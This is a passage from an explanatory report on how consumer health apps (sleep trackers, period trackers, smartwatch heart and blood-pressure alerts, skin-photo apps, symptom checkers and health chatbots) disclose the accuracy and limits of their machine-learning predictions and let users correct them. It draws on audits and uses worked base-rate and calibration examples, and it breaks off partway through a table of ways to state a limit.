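# Transparency and Correction in Consumer Health Apps That Use Machine-Learning Predictions

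## What do health apps predict, and what do transparency and correction mean for them?

A consumer health app is health or wellness software that people use on their own, including the apps that accompany smartwatches and other wearables. Many of these apps use a machine-learning model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from many earlier examples, to infer things that nobody has measured. For example, they infer sleep stages from wrist movements, the likely cause of a rash from a photograph, or the start date of the next period from the dates of past ones. The word "prediction" covers all of these outputs, whether they concern the future or the present.

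Hospitals use similar models, but a clinician usually looks at the output before anyone acts on it. Most consumer apps lack that check. He, Zheng and Ding (2023), in *Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care*, reviewed 32 studies of health AI that companies offer directly to consumers. In 24 of them the app served only consumers, and in only five it also connected to a physician. Users often supply the data too, and their records can have gaps. *Role of nurses in managing menstrual health using mobile tracking* reports that forgetting was the most common reason people failed to log their periods in an app on the day.

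### Who can tell whether a prediction was right

Ground truth is the fact that determines whether a prediction is right. Users can see it immediately for some predictions but will never see it for others.

Users can easily check whether an app has recognized their food correctly. If they photograph couscous and the app labels it as rice, they can see the mistake. The calorie estimate is harder to check because calories aren't visible, so users need at least a kitchen scale and the recipe.

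Users of period trackers find out whether a predicted date was right when bleeding starts, days or weeks later. *Period tracker applications* gave several apps the cycle histories of invented women and compared the predictions for the sixth cycle with the known dates. The predictions were exact for a woman with a regular cycle and 2 to 8 days late for a woman with an irregular one. A wrong date can do harm before the user learns that it is wrong. In the interview study *Flowing data*, one user described her anxiety that she might be pregnant when her period did not come. The same apps predict ovulation, which has no sign as obvious as bleeding, so users generally need a test to confirm it.

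Many period trackers also predict moods and symptoms. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 users of such apps and then tracked their own moods and symptoms for eight weeks. They stress that a period has a physical marker, while only the user knows her actual mood. No test could show that she is wrong about it, but she may have read the prediction before she asked herself how she felt.

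Users, by contrast, can hardly judge their own sleep stages. *Estimating Sleep Stages from Apple Watch* (Apple, 2025) describes how a motion sensor picks up the wrist's movements, including the faint ones caused by breathing, and how an algorithm uses them to classify every 30 seconds of the night as awake, REM (the stage with rapid eye movements), deep or "core" sleep. The ground truth comes from polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements, breathing and other signals, which trained technologists score by eye. Sleepers often fail to notice brief awakenings, so they can't reliably confirm even the "awake" periods the next morning.

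The measured agreement between the watch and the technologists depends on who runs the test. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Apple reports 0.68 for its 2025 algorithm and 0.63 for the previous one, on 299 nights from 166 people. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 adults for a night in a sleep laboratory and found kappas between 0.21 and 0.53. The 0.53 was for an Apple Watch, based on usable data from only 20 people, collected before the 2025 update. Users could not tell from how they feel in the morning which figure is more accurate.

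Checking whether a heart-rhythm alert is correct requires a medical test. Many watches shine light into the skin to follow the pulse, and they issue an alert if its pattern suggests atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Stump, Brügger and Badertscher (2026), in *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, stress that such an alert is not a diagnosis. A diagnosis requires an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and a physician has to review the recording if it comes from a watch. They show one watch ECG that the automatic analysis had labelled atrial fibrillation, but a specialist who read the same trace found a normal rhythm with one extra beat.

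The measured accuracy of an alert also depends on when the confirming test happens. The Apple Heart Study followed 419,297 people, of whom 0.52% received an alert. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that an ECG recorded at the time of the alert confirmed atrial fibrillation in 84% of cases. Of the 450 people who later wore an ECG patch and returned it with usable data, only 34% showed the condition. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a patch that arrives by post can easily miss it, and the other 66% did not necessarily have false alarms. More than 99% of participants got no alert, which many wearers presumably take as good news. Roughly half a billion watches have the necessary sensor, but *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* describes their sensitivity, the share of real cases they catch, as unknown.

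Users of skin-photo apps also have to wait for a professional to confirm or correct a prediction. Google announced an app that it says can identify 288 skin, hair and nail conditions from users' photos. He et al. warn that the app's data lacked diversity, which could lead to overdiagnosis or underdiagnosis in patients who are not White. A dermatologist can often make the diagnosis by looking, though a suspicious mole may need a biopsy.

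Symptom checkers take a description of symptoms and return likely causes, or advice on how urgently to seek care. An examination may show whether a suggested cause was right, but sometimes this becomes clear only later. Advice about urgency is hard to judge even when the cause is known. If someone goes to an emergency department and turns out to be fine, the advice to go may still have been sensible given the information available at the time.

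Health chatbots mix all of these cases in a single reply. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. U.S. users can now connect their medical records and wearable data. A reply might list a medicine the user stopped taking last year, an error they can spot immediately, and then interpret a blood result, which they probably can't check without a doctor. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and advises people to verify important information.

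### What an app can disclose and what a user can correct

Someone who cannot check a prediction has to go by what the app discloses about it. There are four things to disclose:

- that a model made the output, so that users don't mistake it for a measurement;
- what the output rests on, such as wrist motion, logged dates or other users' data;
- how accurate it is;
- for whom it works badly.

An explanation is the part of disclosure that covers how a model works or why it gave a particular prediction. An app can give detailed explanations without disclosing its error rate.

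Apple's sleep paper contains all four. It identifies the stages as the output of an algorithm, names the motion sensor as its source and gives the accuracy figures. It also reports that the earlier version agreed less well with the technologists in people whose breathing stopped or weakened often during the night, and in people who changed stages frequently. But the paper is an eleven-page technical document that most people looking at last night's chart will never open. Period trackers often don't identify their predictions as the output of an algorithm. Zhou and colleagues found that these apps generally avoid AI terms, so many interviewees had to guess which features used AI, and one hadn't known that her apps used it at all. An app can also indicate accuracy in the prediction itself. *Examining Menstrual Tracking to Inform the Design of Personal Informatics Tools* describes some trackers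 that show a single day for the next period and others that show a range of days.

A user can correct the data, the output or the shared model. Fixing the start date of last month's period corrects the data. Changing the label "rice" to "couscous", or dismissing the label, corrects the output. An adjustable prediction is one whose value the user can change before using it, whether or not the model learns from the change. Users can also correct the shared model, which makes predictions for everyone. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, describe the basic version, in which people label examples or mark mistakes and developers use the new labels to retrain the model. A fixed model stays the same in use, whatever users correct.

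The correction channel, meaning the edit screen, "not accurate" button or report form, does not necessarily show which of the three it affects. OpenAI's documentation makes this fairly clear for ChatGPT's health feature. According to the help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can mark a medicine as no longer current, which changes the user's health profile in ChatGPT but not the provider's records or Apple Health. OpenAI also does not train its foundation models on conversations that use the connected data. This is good for privacy, but it means that corrections made in those conversations do not change the shared model.

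People also edit one kind of data to change predictions about something else. Zhou and colleagues interviewed a woman who could not directly correct mood predictions that didn't fit, so she changed her past period dates until they did, reasoning that some of the bleeding might have been spotting. The predictions improved from her point of view, but the period record behind them may well have become less accurate.

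### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a prediction or acting on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress the difference because people can have either one without the other. A person may have little trust in a system but use it because they have no alternative, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust".

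Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, tested how closely trust in health advice is related to reliance on it. The 385 participants, all in the United Kingdom, each read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment in the next few days and self-care. They then saw advice from an OpenAI model, chose again and filled in a questionnaire about trust. The researchers measured reliance by whether participants switched to the advice when it differed from their first choice. Trust and switching correlated at 0.37, but trust accounted for only about a seventh of the variation in switching (0.37 squared is about 0.14). The participants were also judging somebody else's symptoms. A survey in which users call an app trustworthy is therefore weak evidence about how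 they use it.

Appropriate trust matches how often a model is right, so that people accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Researchers often call this behaviour "appropriate reliance". Overreliance means accepting wrong predictions and underreliance means rejecting correct ones, so more reliance isn't necessarily better.

Suppose a hypothetical model makes 100 predictions and 80 are right. User A accepts all of them. User B accepts 72 of the 80 right predictions and 5 of the 20 wrong ones.

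| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions accepted | 100 | 77 |
| Right predictions accepted | 80 | 72 |
| Right predictions rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (overreliance) | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 0 | 15 |
| Good decisions in total | 80 | 87 |

A company that counted acceptances would prefer User A. But A's 80 good decisions only match the model's accuracy, while B makes 87 by rejecting 15 wrong predictions and only 8 right ones. The gap would widen if the model were right only 50 times in 100 and both users carried on as before. A would make 50 good decisions, and B, still accepting 90% of the right predictions and a quarter of the wrong ones, would make about 82. B's acceptance rate doesn't show this skill, because someone who accepted 77 of the original 100 predictions at random would have the same rate and make only about 66 good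 decisions.

The totals weight both kinds of mistake equally, although in health one is often worse than the other. If ignoring a true heart alert did more than about 1.9 times the harm of following up a false one (15 divided by 8), A would have the better result. That would be due entirely to the difference in harm, because A still could not tell a true alert from a false one.

Experimenters usually measure this in two steps: the participant decides alone, sees the model's advice and decides again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter when exactly one side starts out right. If the participant was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct AI reliance and staying put is incorrect self-reliance. If the participant was right and the advice wrong, staying put is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. Two ratios follow:

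- Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)
- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Someone who always switches to the advice scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second. Without the first decision, Raees and Papangelis explain, an experimenter can't distinguish a person who weighed the advice from one who already agreed with it. Of the 22 experiments in their review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with the participants' expertise or stakes.

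These measures fit some health apps much better than others. They suit symptom checkers, because people have a view about whether to see a doctor before they open the app, but not sleep trackers, because nobody has an independent estimate of their deep sleep to keep or revise. Mood predictions are even harder to study this way, because all four outcomes require the experimenter to know the correct answer, and only the participant whose judgement is being tested could supply it.

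## What do current apps disclose, and what do they leave out?

Disclosures about a prediction can appear in five places. People usually first see the store listing, the page on Apple's App Store or Google Play where they install the app. They then see the first-run screens, which often ask for consent. A label can appear beside the prediction, such as the word "estimated" next to a date. Explanation pages are behind an information button or on the company's website, and the legal text is in the terms of use and privacy policy.

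The label probably matters most, because it is all that someone glancing at a predicted date will see. It is also the hardest of the five to study, because researchers have to install each app, create an account and enter enough data to produce a prediction. A program, by contrast, can collect thousands of store listings and privacy policies. The large audits therefore cover text that few users see when they read a prediction, while audits of the screens cover only a few apps.

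### What companies publish about their own predictions

Among wearables, Apple's sleep paper is a good example of what a company can publish. Companies disclose very little about readiness scores, which many watches and rings produce by combining heart rate, sleep and recent activity into one number that represents how well the body has recovered. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, a 2025 test of wearables on healthy adults, notes that some makers offer a little insight into their algorithms but reveal hardly anything about what changes the "readiness" or "recovery" score, which is typically the figure that users see. In August 2026, *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* still described the algorithms and weightings as largely undisclosed.

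Sleep stages can be checked against polysomnography, but no equivalent test exists for readiness, so publishing the weightings behind a readiness score wouldn't settle whether the score is right. A company could still disclose which measurements go into the score and whether people with low scores perform or feel worse the next day.

Apps should also disclose software updates, because companies may change how they calculate resting heart rate, according to the same 2025 test. If a user's resting heart rate drops by three beats per minute in the week of an update, she can't tell whether her fitness improved or the calculation changed unless the app notes the change.

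Even a company that publishes accuracy figures may have tested something other than what the user sees. In *Contextual equivalence for accurate comparison of wearables requires transparency*, a reply to the wearable maker WHOOP, Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025) defend this point. They test the figure a paying customer gets in the app, without asking companies for special access to the underlying data, because many processing steps lie between the sensor's record of individual heartbeats and the number on the screen. A later step can distort the result even if the sensor times heartbeats very well.

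Sleep charts have a different problem, because they show strong and weak predictions in the same way. According to *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, a July 2026 review, wearables commonly detect at least 95% of the time a person spends asleep. For individual sleep stages, they detect roughly 50% to 86%, depending on the stage and the device. They also tend to mistake wakefulness for light sleep, so people who lie awake for long stretches will often see a total that is too high. These are presumably the people most likely to care about the total, and a short note beside it could tell them that it may be an overestimate.

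The most useful detail missing from period trackers may be which data their predictions use. *Mobile Apps for Women's Physiology Tracking* (Cedro and Glinkowski, 2026) reviews 40 studies of period and fertility trackers. Some apps use only the dates of past periods, while others add body temperature, hormone tests or data from a wearable. In one small study of women with regular cycles, predictions of the fertile days were 88.1% accurate with wearable data and 76.8% accurate with the calendar alone, judged against a hormone test. A user who knew that her app used only dates would have some reason to be more careful, and she would need to be more careful still if her cycles were irregular, since the study excluded such women. Cedro and Glinkowski found that only a small subset of apps had reported formal clinical validation or regulatory clearance, and they recommend that future evaluations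 state uncertainty explicitly.

A tracker that explains its forecasts may still leave other outputs unlabelled. Zhou and colleagues showed their interviewees screenshots of the period and fertility predictions in Flo, one of the most widely used trackers, and checked whether they noticed any explanations. Flo does not label its suggested log entries as predictions.

In June 2026, Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which brings its skin-cancer AI to an ordinary smartphone. The announcement shows how an impressive statement about evidence can leave the user's main question unanswered (Skin Analytics, 2026). The company says that lesions of no concern are "definitively marked as such" and that the software flags suspect ones for medical assessment. It cites its new regulatory clearance and its role in one in nine urgent skin cancer assessments in England. It also says that every cancer its system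 detects is validated against histopathology, the microscopic examination of removed tissue.

Someone whose mole gets the all-clear will probably not see a doctor, so they need to know how many cancers the software misses. Measuring that requires following up the lesions the software cleared, not just checking the cancers it detected. The company's experience also comes from clinical practice, and DERM Zero works without a dermoscope, the magnifying instrument dermatologists use to inspect moles. The most relevant figure for users would be the miss rate on phone photos they take themselves.

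Health chatbots usually give a general warning, such as OpenAI's advice to verify important information. The same warning applies to every reply, so users can't tell from it which parts of a reply are most likely to be wrong. OpenAI is more specific about which data it keeps out of training.

### Symptom checkers without reasons or confidence levels

*A Comprehensive Comparison and Evaluation of AI-Powered Healthcare Mobile Applications' Usability* (Alduhailan, Alshamari and Wahsheh, 2025) compares three symptom checkers, Ada, Mediktor and WebMD. Usability experts checked each app against 13 design principles. Ten were standard, such as clear error messages, and the researchers added three for AI: the app should explain how it produces its output, make clear what it can and cannot do, and be reliable. The experts rated each problem from 0 (no problem) to 4 ("usability catastrophe"). Separately,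 lay users carried out five tasks in each app, such as starting an assessment for back pain, a cough or a fever.

None of the three apps, Ada, WebMD and Mediktor, gave a rationale for its suggestions, a confidence level or a link to clinical guidelines. Experts rated the AI explainability of both Ada and WebMD 4, 4 and 4, where 4 is the worst possible score, and that of Mediktor 3, 4 and 2. Lay users still gave Ada the highest usability score, so an app can be pleasant to use even if it explains almost nothing. Users often hesitated over the outputs or misread them. They asked for optional details and a summary of how their answers had influenced the result.

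The paper's abstract lists five experts and thirty users, but parts of the results section describe four experts and twelve users. WebMD's average usability score also appears as both 56.8 and 70.6 out of 100. These discrepancies are a good reason to distrust the usability scores. They matter less for the finding about missing explanations, which anyone could have checked by opening the apps. Still, that finding covers only three apps in the versions available at the time, and a single update could add a confidence level.

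Alduhailan and colleagues suggest that confidence levels and explanations can increase trust and safety. Their study can't show this, because all three apps lacked these features and there was no comparison with users who had them. The five tasks tested navigation, and none required users to judge whether a suggestion was right.

Users seem less dissatisfied than the experts. In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, a 2026 study from Bangladesh, 137 people used one of three symptom checkers (Ada, WebMD or Symptomate) and rated its explainability. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5. The experts gave two of these apps their worst ratings for explainability.

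The participants were mostly undergraduates, and 68% were between 18 and 24, so other users might have been harsher. But the gap may also come from what people count as an explanation. About 94% said they were familiar with AI, but only 39% recognized the term "explainable AI". People can easily mistake a description of a possible illness for an explanation, even if it contains no reason why the app suggested that illness to them. If so, companies can't use satisfaction ratings as evidence that they disclose enough.

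### Skin apps disclose their price more often than their evidence

Researchers have audited skin apps repeatedly, so it is possible to check for changes over time. The latest audit comes from the AI task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV), a professional society. Sangers and colleagues published it in July 2026. They searched the Apple and Google stores in 44 European countries and found 420 dermatology apps, most of them for the general public, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026).

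That first search took place in January 2024, and the team updated the part on AI skin-cancer apps in May 2026, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026). The number of such apps had grown from about 21 to 38, and the team compared the 38 with the EADV's recommendations for good practice. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

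| What the public information covered | Share | Apps (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Download cost | 92% | 35 |
| User privacy | 87% | 33 |
| Involvement of dermatologists or other disciplines in development | 42% | 16 |
| Consent to commercial use of data | 37% | 14 |
| Extent of clinical validation | 32% | 12 |
| Diverse skin tones in the training data | 21% | 8 |
| Comparable performance across patient groups and devices | 13% | 5 |
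| Monitoring after release | 8% | 3 |

Nearly all the apps disclosed what they cost and how they handle privacy, but most disclosed little about the quality of their predictions. Only five addressed whether they work equally well for different patients and on different phones. This gap is especially serious for skin apps, because developers have trained many skin-image models mostly on images of lighter skin. At most seven apps covered explainability, and at most seven described how to report an error.

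Most developers did not answer the team's requests for further documentation, so the team had to rely mainly on store descriptions and public websites. These sources can understate or overstate what an app tells its users. An app that shows a warning on its results screen is counted as having none if the store page omits it. An app whose website cites a clinical trial is counted as disclosing its validation, though most of its users may never visit the website. The table is therefore a good guide to what people can find out before they install an app, but a weaker guide to what they see when they use it.

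An earlier audit by Wongvibulsin and colleagues, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in March 2024, found many of the same gaps. They searched the two stores in November and December 2023, and 78% of the apps they analysed were for the general public, according to Practical Dermatology's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns*. The search returned 909 apps, 391 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, and 41 met the criteria, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2024). The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved none of the 41, and only two included a disclaimer about the lack of regulatory approval.

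The Medical Republic's *Derm and skin cancer apps not trustworthy…yet* reports that 51% of the apps gave no information about their algorithm. Only six gave any information about their training data, and it was vague. Nineteen did not disclose how they used the photos users submitted. A quarter of the apps claimed to make a diagnosis, but none of these had a scientific publication to support the claim. Two of these also had no warning that the result might be inaccurate and was not a formal diagnosis.

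Two audits give little reason to think that newer apps come with better evidence. Five of the 41 apps in the 2023 search (12%) had support from peer-reviewed research. Of the 17 AI skin-cancer apps that the EADV team added in May 2026, only one was linked to any peer-reviewed evidence. The audits covered different regions and somewhat different kinds of app, so these figures do not prove a decline. Almost half of the 38 apps were additions since the first search, so an audit of this market goes out of date fairly quickly.

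The audits also differ in what they recommend developers disclose. Wongvibulsin and colleagues ask for at least six things: the algorithm, the datasets, the extent of clinician input, supporting publications, the handling of photos, and privacy safeguards. This list would be more useful to a researcher evaluating an app than to someone with a worrying mole, who could read all six items and still not know how often the app misses a cancer unless they looked it up in a publication. The EADV's recommendations come closer to addressing this because they include performance across patient groups and devices.

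### Privacy policies cover the data and skip the prediction

The largest audits are of privacy policies. Javed and Bhojanam (2025), in *Evaluating privacy policies of AI-powered mHealth iOS applications*, compiled a dataset of 2,231 AI-powered health apps from Apple's App Store. They found a publicly accessible policy for 68% of the apps, and only 11.2% of those policies mentioned using health data to train AI systems. That is about 170 policies, or fewer than one in twelve of all the apps.

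A policy may not mention training because the company doesn't train on user data, because it bought a finished model, or because it does train on user data but doesn't disclose it. The figure therefore doesn't show that the other companies train on health data in secret. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from the policy alone, and neither can a user who wonders whether her corrections will teach the model anything. The question matters more for AI apps because, according to *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, they often collect many times more behavioural data than conventional health apps.

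Javed and Bhojanam repeated the method of an older study, which provides a rough baseline. *Availability and quality of mobile health app privacy policies* (Sunyaev, Dehling and colleagues, 2014) found that only 183 (30.5%) of the 600 most commonly used health apps on Apple and Android devices had a privacy policy. The two samples are not equivalent, but popular apps are presumably more likely to have a policy than obscure ones, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

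Privacy policies are easier to find than they were a decade ago, but even a good one can leave users uninformed about an app's predictions. The clearest evidence comes from two papers on the same 16 health chatbots. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (Wairimu and Iwaya, 2025) selected the apps from Google Play in early 2025, with installs ranging from a few thousand to more than 10 million. It compared each privacy policy with nine criteria based on Google's rules, such as whether the policy names the developer, lists the data collected and explains how long the company keeps them.

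Eleven of the 16 chatbot apps met all nine privacy criteria. Two lacked an accessible policy, and four did not disclose how long they keep data. None of the criteria covers how accurate the chatbot's answers are, what model produces them, or which people it works badly for. The companion paper, *On the Privacy, Security, and Algorithmic Transparency*, reports a general lack of transparency about how the chatbots work.

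Wairimu and Iwaya also checked the policies against the apps' code, which the audits of store listings and policy texts do not do. They found that 15 of the 16 apps contained third-party trackers, which are pieces of code that can send data about users to other companies. One app contained 15 trackers, but its policy listed only a payment service and Google's own services. Finding an undisclosed tracker doesn't prove that it sent anything sensitive, but it shows that a policy can be incomplete.

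A researcher can search an app's code for a known tracker in minutes. Checking a stated accuracy figure takes longer, because the researcher has to find people whose true condition is known and run their cases through the app. This probably helps explain why far more audits have been done of privacy than of what apps disclose about their errors.

The two papers also don't warn users about any particular app, because the researchers withheld the names for legal reasons. *Can I Trust This Chatbot?* (2025), by contrast, examined the sign-up screens, in-app controls and privacy policies of 12 health chatbots and names them all, including Wysa, Youper, Symptomate and Ada. It adds that the list is neither an endorsement nor a criticism.

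Privacy ratings of wearables, like those of chatbots, don't measure accuracy. *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, a 2025 review, rated the data policies of 17 manufacturers on 24 criteria. Total scores could range from 24 (lowest risk) to 72 (highest). Google did best with 33, and Xiaomi did worst with 60. Apple and Oura were also among the companies with the fewest "high risk" ratings. All 24 criteria are about privacy, so a buyer can't use the ranking to judge how well a device recognizes deep sleep.

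### Why companies disclose so little

Trade secrecy is the most obvious reason for these omissions. Wearable makers treat their algorithms as proprietary, and a competitor could copy a published readiness formula. This can justify withholding the formula, but it is a poor reason to withhold the error rate. Knowing that a sleep tracker often mistakes wakefulness for light sleep does not show a competitor how to build one. Apple, which competes with other wearable makers, has published accuracy figures for its sleep algorithm.

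Another possible explanation is that many companies have no error rate to disclose. Few skin apps have peer-reviewed evidence, which suggests this, although a company can run tests without publishing them. Most of the developers that the EADV team contacted never replied, so it is hard to know which explanation applies to which app.

Another possible defence is that users don't read disclosures. This is easy to believe of privacy policies. The policies in Javed and Bhojanam's dataset average 2,784 words, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. Their mean readability score is 13.48. If this is a U.S. school grade, as such scores usually are, the average policy takes some college education to understand.

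User reviews offer some evidence that people don't care much about how an algorithm works. *Inconsistent Performance* (Mohajeri and Cheng, 2022) analysed 120 reviews of six popular Android health apps that adapt to the user, including a step counter, a meditation app and WebMD's symptom checker. Accuracy came up 53 times and "transparency and clarity" only 13 times. Even the 13 may overstate interest in how the algorithms work, because the category included praise for easy-to-read charts.

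Accuracy was the reviewers' most frequent concern, and it is something an app can disclose. The reviews suggest that users would skip a page about the algorithm but might well read a line about how often it is wrong. The sample is small, since it includes only the 20 reviews of each app that Google Play ranked "most relevant". It also leaves out everyone who stopped using an app without writing a review.

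*Analyzing Description, User Understanding and Expectations of AI in Mobile Health Applications*, by Su and colleagues, examined the store descriptions and user reviews of 40 popular health apps that claimed to use AI. The reviews showed that users expected accuracy from features that recognized or predicted something. When the description of the AI was inadequate, users tried to find out for themselves how it worked and how well. The data were collected in 2020, before chatbots based on large language models became common, so the study's account of what the apps contained is out of date, though the users' behaviour may have persisted. Users can check a step counter by counting a hundred steps and looking at the screen, but they can't check an app's reading of a sleep stage or a mole this way.

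## How can an app state its accuracy and limits, and do users understand what it says?

If a health app advertises its alerts as "95% accurate", an alert for a rare condition can have as low as a 15% chance of being right. Many people would probably take the claim to mean that the chance is 95%.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Two figures describe how well a model detects a condition: its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and its specificity, the share of people without the condition who get no alert. Someone who has just received an alert needs a different figure, the chance that the alert is right. This also depends on prevalence, the share of users who have the condition:

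Share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The share of alerts that are true is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, true and false. Suppose 10,000 people use a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of them have the condition. Of the 100 people who have it, 90 get an alert. Of the 9,900 who don't, 5% get one too, or 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are true, or about 15%.

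The same model does much better among people who are more likely to have the condition, for example because they are older.

| 10,000 users | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 900 |
| False alerts | 495 | 450 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 67% |
| Cases the model misses | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of having the condition despite no alert | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% |

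Overall accuracy is nearly the same in both groups, but an alert is far more likely to be correct in the second group, and the absence of an alert is somewhat less likely to be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide in the first group because an app that never issued any alerts would be right about 99% of those users, compared with 95% for the model.

Apple's high blood pressure alert, which the FDA cleared in September 2025, uses the watch's optical sensor to look for suspicious patterns in blood flow. Its sensitivity is 41.2% and its specificity 92.3%, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. The watch misses more than half of the people who have high blood pressure without knowing it. Researchers at the Universities of Utah and Pennsylvania combined these figures with a national health survey to estimate what an alert means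 for different Americans, and University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) reports the results.

| Adults with no known high blood pressure | Chance of having it | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A 25-year-old who gets an alert has slightly less than a 50 percent chance of having high blood pressure. A 65-year-old who gets no alert still has about a one in three chance of having it. The researchers worry that such people may feel reassured and skip a measurement with a cuff.

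Anyone can reproduce the table with two multipliers. An alert multiplies the odds of having high blood pressure by 5.35, and no alert multiplies them by 0.64. For people under 30, the odds start at 14 to 86, or 0.16. Multiplying by 5.35 gives 0.87, which is a probability of 47% (0.87 ÷ 1.87). The same two multipliers produce every row, so the differences between groups in the table come entirely from prevalence. MedTech Dive reports that the feature's performance varied by age, race and ethnicity, which could suggest that the sensor works better on some people than on others. If it does, the true differences could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

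MedTech Dive reports that, among all eligible adults, about 69% of those who get an alert have high blood pressure, and about 79% of those who get no alert don't have it. These figures imply a prevalence of about 29% and an overall accuracy of about 77%. A watch that never issued an alert would be 71% accurate. Describing the feature as "77% accurate" would therefore make it sound only slightly better than such a watch, even though an alert more than triples a young adult's probability of having high blood pressure.

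A single figure can also omit how often an app runs its check. Suppose the hypothetical model above checked healthy users once a month. If its errors were independent, 46% of those users would get at least one false alert within a year, because 0.95 to the power of 12 is 0.54. In practice, whatever causes a false alert one month may well cause another the next, so fewer users would probably get one. A company could avoid this problem by stating how many healthy users get a false alert in a year of normal use.

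Many health apps already have their users' ages, so they could also state the figure for each user's age group. For Apple's feature, the message might be "About half of people under 30 who get this alert have high blood pressure. Check yours with a cuff."

### Calibrated probabilities and ranges

An app can also show a probability, such as a 70% chance that a rash is eczema. This helps only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the predictions given at 70% are correct. A company can test this by counting how many of its model's predictions at about 70% were right, then doing the same at other probabilities.

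A calibrated probability can still be useless. If an app told every adult eligible for Apple's feature that they had a 29% chance of high blood pressure, its predictions would be almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody would learn anything about their own blood pressure.

An app's predictions can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for every group of users. Suppose a period tracker gives each prediction a 70% chance of being right to within two days. The predictions are right 85% of the time for women with regular cycles and 55% of the time for women with irregular ones. If each group receives half the predictions, the average is 70%, but the app understates its accuracy for women with regular cycles and overstates it for women with irregular ones. Companies therefore need to check calibration separately for groups that are likely to differ.

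Users can rarely check an app's stated accuracy for themselves. A woman gets about 13 period predictions a year. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 70% confidence, it will get five or fewer right about 15% of the time, so a bad run is weak evidence that the app overstates its accuracy. The company can check much more reliably because it can compare millions of predicted dates with the dates users later log.

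When an app predicts a date, a range is often easier to use than a probability. Suppose a woman's cycles average 29 days, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 3 days. If their lengths follow a normal distribution, about 80% fall within 1.28 standard deviations, or 3.8 days, of the average. Rounding to 4 days, the app could say her next period is likely to start 25 to 33 days after her last one began. Many apps show only the middle date, which would be exactly right in about 13% of her cycles.

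Such an app would show the same date to a woman with the same average but a standard deviation of 1 day, although her 80% range is little more than a day either side. The single date does not show this difference in range, which is what matters most to someone deciding when to start carrying pads.

The company also has to choose how certain the range should be. A 95% range for the first woman would stretch almost 6 days on either side (1.96 × 3), or about 12 days in total. It would rarely be wrong, but it would be too wide to help much in planning a holiday.

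New users need wider ranges, because the app has only a rough idea of their average and of how much their cycles vary. The standard formula for a range based on *n* logged cycles is:

Average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the logged cycles, and *t* replaces 1.28 and is larger when fewer cycles are logged. If *s* is 3 days, the 80% range extends 4.8 days either side of the prediction after six logged cycles and 6.5 days after three. An app can narrow these ranges by using other users' data, though this works badly for women whose cycles are unlike most people's. The formula also assumes that the records are complete. If a user forgets to log one period, the app counts two ordinary cycles as one of about 58 days.

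### Six ways to state a limit

Percentages and ranges are only two of the options. The wording in this table is invented.

| Form | Example | What a user can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This app can make mistakes." | That any prediction may be wrong | It is the same for good and bad predictions |
| Confidence level | "Eczema: 70% likely" | How far to trust this prediction | It misleads if it isn't calibrated |
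| Range | "Next period: 10–18 June" | How far off the date could be | It can be too wide to act on |
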